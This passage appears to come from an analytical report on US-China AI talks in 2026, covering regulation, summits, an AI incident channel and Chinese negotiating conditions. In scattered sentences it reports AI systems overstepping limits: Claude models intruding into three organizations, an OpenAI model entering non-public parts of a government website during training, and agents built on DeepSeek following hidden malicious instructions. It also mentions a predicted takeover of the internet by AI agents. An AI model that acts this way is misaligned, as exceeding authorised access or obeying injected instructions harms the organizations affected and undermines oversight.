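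Chinese regulators do not always need a precise rule, though. They can summon a company, as they did with Nvidia, or investigate it, as the CAC reportedly did with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Few Chinese companies would resist as openly as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. China's government can therefore bind its companies more easily, but this does not help outsiders check whether it has.

### What Chinese companies show to outsiders

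The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. A company may do the security assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, so the process does not guarantee an independent audit. The officials who check the results answer to the government that would negotiate with Washington.

Voluntary disclosure is uneven. Half of the leading developers that Concordia AI surveyed had published no recent safety results. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models and be more open about safety. Breaking them carries no legal penalty, as with the White House pledges. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing it.

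Open weights let anyone with enough computing power test a model without asking permission. An American government laboratory tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025 and reported that agents built on one of them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Outsiders can examine Claude's weights this way only if Anthropic agrees.

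An auditor who downloads a model still needs access to the company to learn how it trained the model, whether the model escaped during a test, and what data the company's other products send back to it. METR has such access at Anthropic, but there is no well-known equivalent at a Chinese laboratory. Even in the United States, the company sets the terms of access. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face breach, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Mission Local reported that the inquiry covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

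If Washington asked Beijing to meet the second condition too, China could easily show that its rules bind Chinese companies. It would have more trouble showing that the rules address the dangers the talks are supposed to cover, or that anyone outside the government can verify the results. American companies disclose more about dangerous capabilities and are starting to admit outside auditors, but they do so mostly voluntarily.

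| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary federal review of the most capable closed models, for up to 30 days | Compulsory security assessment before a public chatbot opens |
| Main subject of the tests | Hacking and other national security risks | Political and other harmful content, discrimination, rights and accuracy |
| Open models | Exempt from the federal review; SB 53 applies if the developer is large enough | A public service must register; the position of weights published without one is unclear |
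| Publication of results | California requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; the federal benchmark is classified | The CAC names registered services but does not publish their results |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January 2027; narrow definitions | One to four hours for most operators after a serious cybersecurity incident in their own systems |
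| Third-party audits | Six companies have pledged to hire auditors by 31 December 2026; no federal law requires it | Companies may use an outside assessor or assess themselves |

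## What became of the talks

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, three weeks after the post appeared. Washington had met neither condition by then. The two governments later agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

### Amodei's essay and the ministry's reply

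The dispute over AI worsened in the weeks before that exchange. In the second week of September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that without one, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, arguing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". But he accepted that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", ABC News reported.

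The essay partly supported the post's accusation, since in it the head of an American AI company asked his government to hold back foreign competitors in the name of safety. But Amodei also asked for stricter regulation of his own industry and for cooperation with Beijing, which readers of the post would not have expected. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic too, though a company that is already ahead would lose less than one that is trying to catch up.

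On Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. He said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance. Like the post's writer, he objected to Americans presenting Chinese progress as a danger, but his answer was much milder. He did not call Anthropic a monster or a symptom of an American disease, and he set no terms for the talks in the remarks that ABC News quoted.

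A harsher editorial in the *Global Times* on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions" against China. State media could attack Amodei in these terms while the ministry, ten days before Xi's visit, avoided saying anything that would make a meeting awkward.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, put the Chinese objection more practically, asking what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with the safety of frontier models while denying it the chips to build them. An American negotiator would have needed an answer to her question, which is close to the post's first condition.

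### The September exchange in New York

The two governments discussed AI in New York during trade talks between Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer, and both later announced a "next exchange" on the subject. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) dates the talks to Sunday 20 September and mentions AI only in its last sentence. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, gave AI more weight, saying that He Lifeng and Bessent had held their "first dialogue" on it as the lead negotiators in the trade consultations, according to a CCTV report republished by 华尔街见闻. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so the dialogue was the first only within those consultations.

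Holding the exchange there had advantages for Beijing, since trade negotiators can link AI to tariffs and chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. But a vice premier and a treasury secretary are unlikely to settle which capabilities make a model dangerous. Melanie Hart had complained that China often sent people without technical knowledge to the Geneva talks, and the New York meeting did not obviously solve that problem on either side.

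Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Otherwise the two sides seem mainly to have stated their positions, judging by what a person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian in October.

In the same week, on 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei asked the Security Council for international controls on AI. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. His proposal is closer to the post's offer of joint testing and joint restriction than anything the two governments have published.

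Pakistan's representative warned the council that governments must not use safety measures to deny technology to other countries, Roytburg reported. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. The argument behind the first condition therefore had support outside China, at least among its partners.

### Two accounts of the September summit

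Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to them.

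The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts. The passages are almost identical apart from the terms and the date.

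| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference between "by November" and "in November" is small, but only the first would have allowed a meeting in October. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November for the next round, so the Chinese wording was probably deliberate.

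The two governments' different names for the technology could matter more. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general. As long as American officials follow him, the two names mean the same thing. If they went back to the researchers' meaning, the United States could argue that the channel did not cover an incident involving an ordinary model.

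Neither passage mentions a jointly drawn line, an investigation of an American company or an audit. Agreeing to "exchange views" is also a weak commitment, and the American side wanted a weak one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported his remark and added that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

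ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but reported that experts still valued the working groups set up there. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the unresolved questions. By 28 September, Beijing was nonetheless calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Yuyuan Tantian had written that negotiations would "have no meaning" until the two sides settled who defines the boundaries, which they had not done.

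### The channel for AI incidents

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the summit, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

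The post did not mention the three intrusions by Claude models. If one of the three organizations affected had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing in time to limit the damage, because the earliest intrusion happened in April and Anthropic did not notice it until July. Once Anthropic knew, no American law clearly required it to tell the government. If it had reported the intrusions anyway, officials would still have had to decide whether a stolen database with several hundred rows was a national security matter.

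A channel between governments can carry only what those governments know, so China cannot rely on American warnings if American companies are free to withhold information from Washington. This is a practical argument for Beijing's second condition, though the post did not make it. Washington could make the same argument, because China's reporting rules have a similar gap.

In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during a training and evaluation exercise. It is unclear from the published terms whether the United States would tell China about an incident like this in a third country, although both sides might learn from it.

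In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) pointed out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thought the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but that a belief that had become official US policy was an obstacle to this.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent described American hopes for the next talks at a dinner in New York on the evening of 10 November. The dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he also wanted the two sides to compare their standards for testing large models. According to EconoTimes, his expected agenda also included checks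 on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which was listed in China's public summary of the dialogue.

Comparing test standards would have been a first step towards the joint testing that Yuyuan Tantian had proposed. Oddly, Bessent proposed the comparison, while China spoke only generally about risks and benefits. Perhaps Beijing did not want to commit publicly before the meeting. It may also have been reluctant to discuss pre-release checks, which would be hardest on companies that publish their models openly, as many Chinese developers do.

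On 12 November China Daily, an official English-language newspaper, published an editorial in Chinese that welcomed the dialogue as a way to manage risks. It accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, and urged it not to politicise technology. The same complaint was behind the first condition, but the editorial used it to argue that the United States should change course, not that China should stay away.

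Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), wrote that the two had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. It also reported that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting. The Chinese account repeated what Xi had said in September, that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

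The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim in an interview with the television channel CNBC. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He counted this among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu's Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so Bessent's description is the main evidence for what the two men agreed.

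That description is unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quoted Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover only a large strike. Bessent did not explain what makes an action major or how closely a person must be involved. An officer who reviews each target has far more control than one who approves a list of 500 in the morning and lets the system choose the order and timing.

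If the understanding is real, it is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also resembles one of the limits on Claude that Anthropic had refused to remove for the Pentagon. By the end of November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

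The evidence up to late November does not establish whether the separate round of the AI dialogue took place or, if it did, who attended and what they agreed. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date for it. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for that month. This suggests that he did not count the presidents' meeting as the promised round, although he may have been repeating the September announcement. Bessent had led the American side in New York and was also in Shenzhen, so he could have held an AI session with Chinese officials there, but the understanding he described afterwards was between the two presidents.

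### The conditions after three months

Nothing the two governments made public met either condition. The first was that they jointly draw a line between security threats and commercial competition, and the September texts contain no such line. The "guardrails" that Trump mentioned in Shenzhen could become one, but so far they are undefined. The military understanding covers how armies use AI, so it would not help a negotiator decide whether a cheap Chinese programming model is a security threat.

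Meanwhile, the United States continued to impose restrictions without Beijing's agreement, though the White House may have had good security reasons for them. Besides the new chip restrictions, it added several Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist in late November, one of them linked to Alibaba, according to a Caixin headline.

China's second condition was that the United States prove that its rules bind its own companies. There is no sign that Washington investigated an American company or promised an audit because China had asked. American officials also did not publish the explanation of identification mechanisms demanded in the post. The American companies' pledge to accept independent audits came within days of the September summit, but the summit texts do not mention it. The only investigation of AI companies that even loosely matches the demand is the one Chinese regulators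 reportedly opened into DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### Three ways to read the post

If Yuyuan Tantian was announcing a real precondition, China either dropped it within three weeks or interpreted it very narrowly. The narrow interpretation is possible, because the post ruled out only "substantive" talks and the New York exchange seems to have had little substance. China's refusal to commit publicly to Bessent's more detailed agenda also fits this interpretation. But the American side did not want much substance either. Trump hoped to leave AI "exactly where it is" and Kratsios warned against global governance, which could explain the thin results without a Chinese precondition. There would be much stronger evidence of a precondition if China had refused to attend a round and cited one of the conditions as its reason.

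The record better fits the view that the conditions were a bargaining position. The post appeared while the agenda was still unsettled and shortly before a summit at which Xi wanted looser chip controls. China then settled for much less than it had demanded in the post, as it had in the tariff talks of 2025. It also repeated the first condition's argument later, in the *China Daily* editorial. But the bargaining produced nothing visible on chips, where American policy became stricter. The private negotiations might also have differed considerably from the public record, since neither government has published what He Lifeng asked for in New York.

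There is also good evidence that the post was meant for readers in China. Yuyuan Tantian published it in Chinese on WeChat, with a mocking headline and long passages about Amodei's saviour complex that would have been useless to a negotiator. The post prepared readers to blame Washington if the talks failed. When the talks went ahead, the account changed its tone, and in October it published an article with a title about picking the "low-hanging fruit" of US-China cooperation on AI. But the people behind the account knew that foreign journalists read it for signs of official thinking, and Bloomberg reported the conditions within a day.

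The two conditions may have had different purposes. Chinese officials and official newspapers argued against treating competition as a security threat both before and after the post, so the first condition looks like part of a real negotiating position. The second condition, the demand for investigations and audits of American companies, appears neither in Guo's reply to Amodei nor in the September text on AI. It looks more like a debating point, meant to show Chinese readers that Washington was asking for something it had not done itself.
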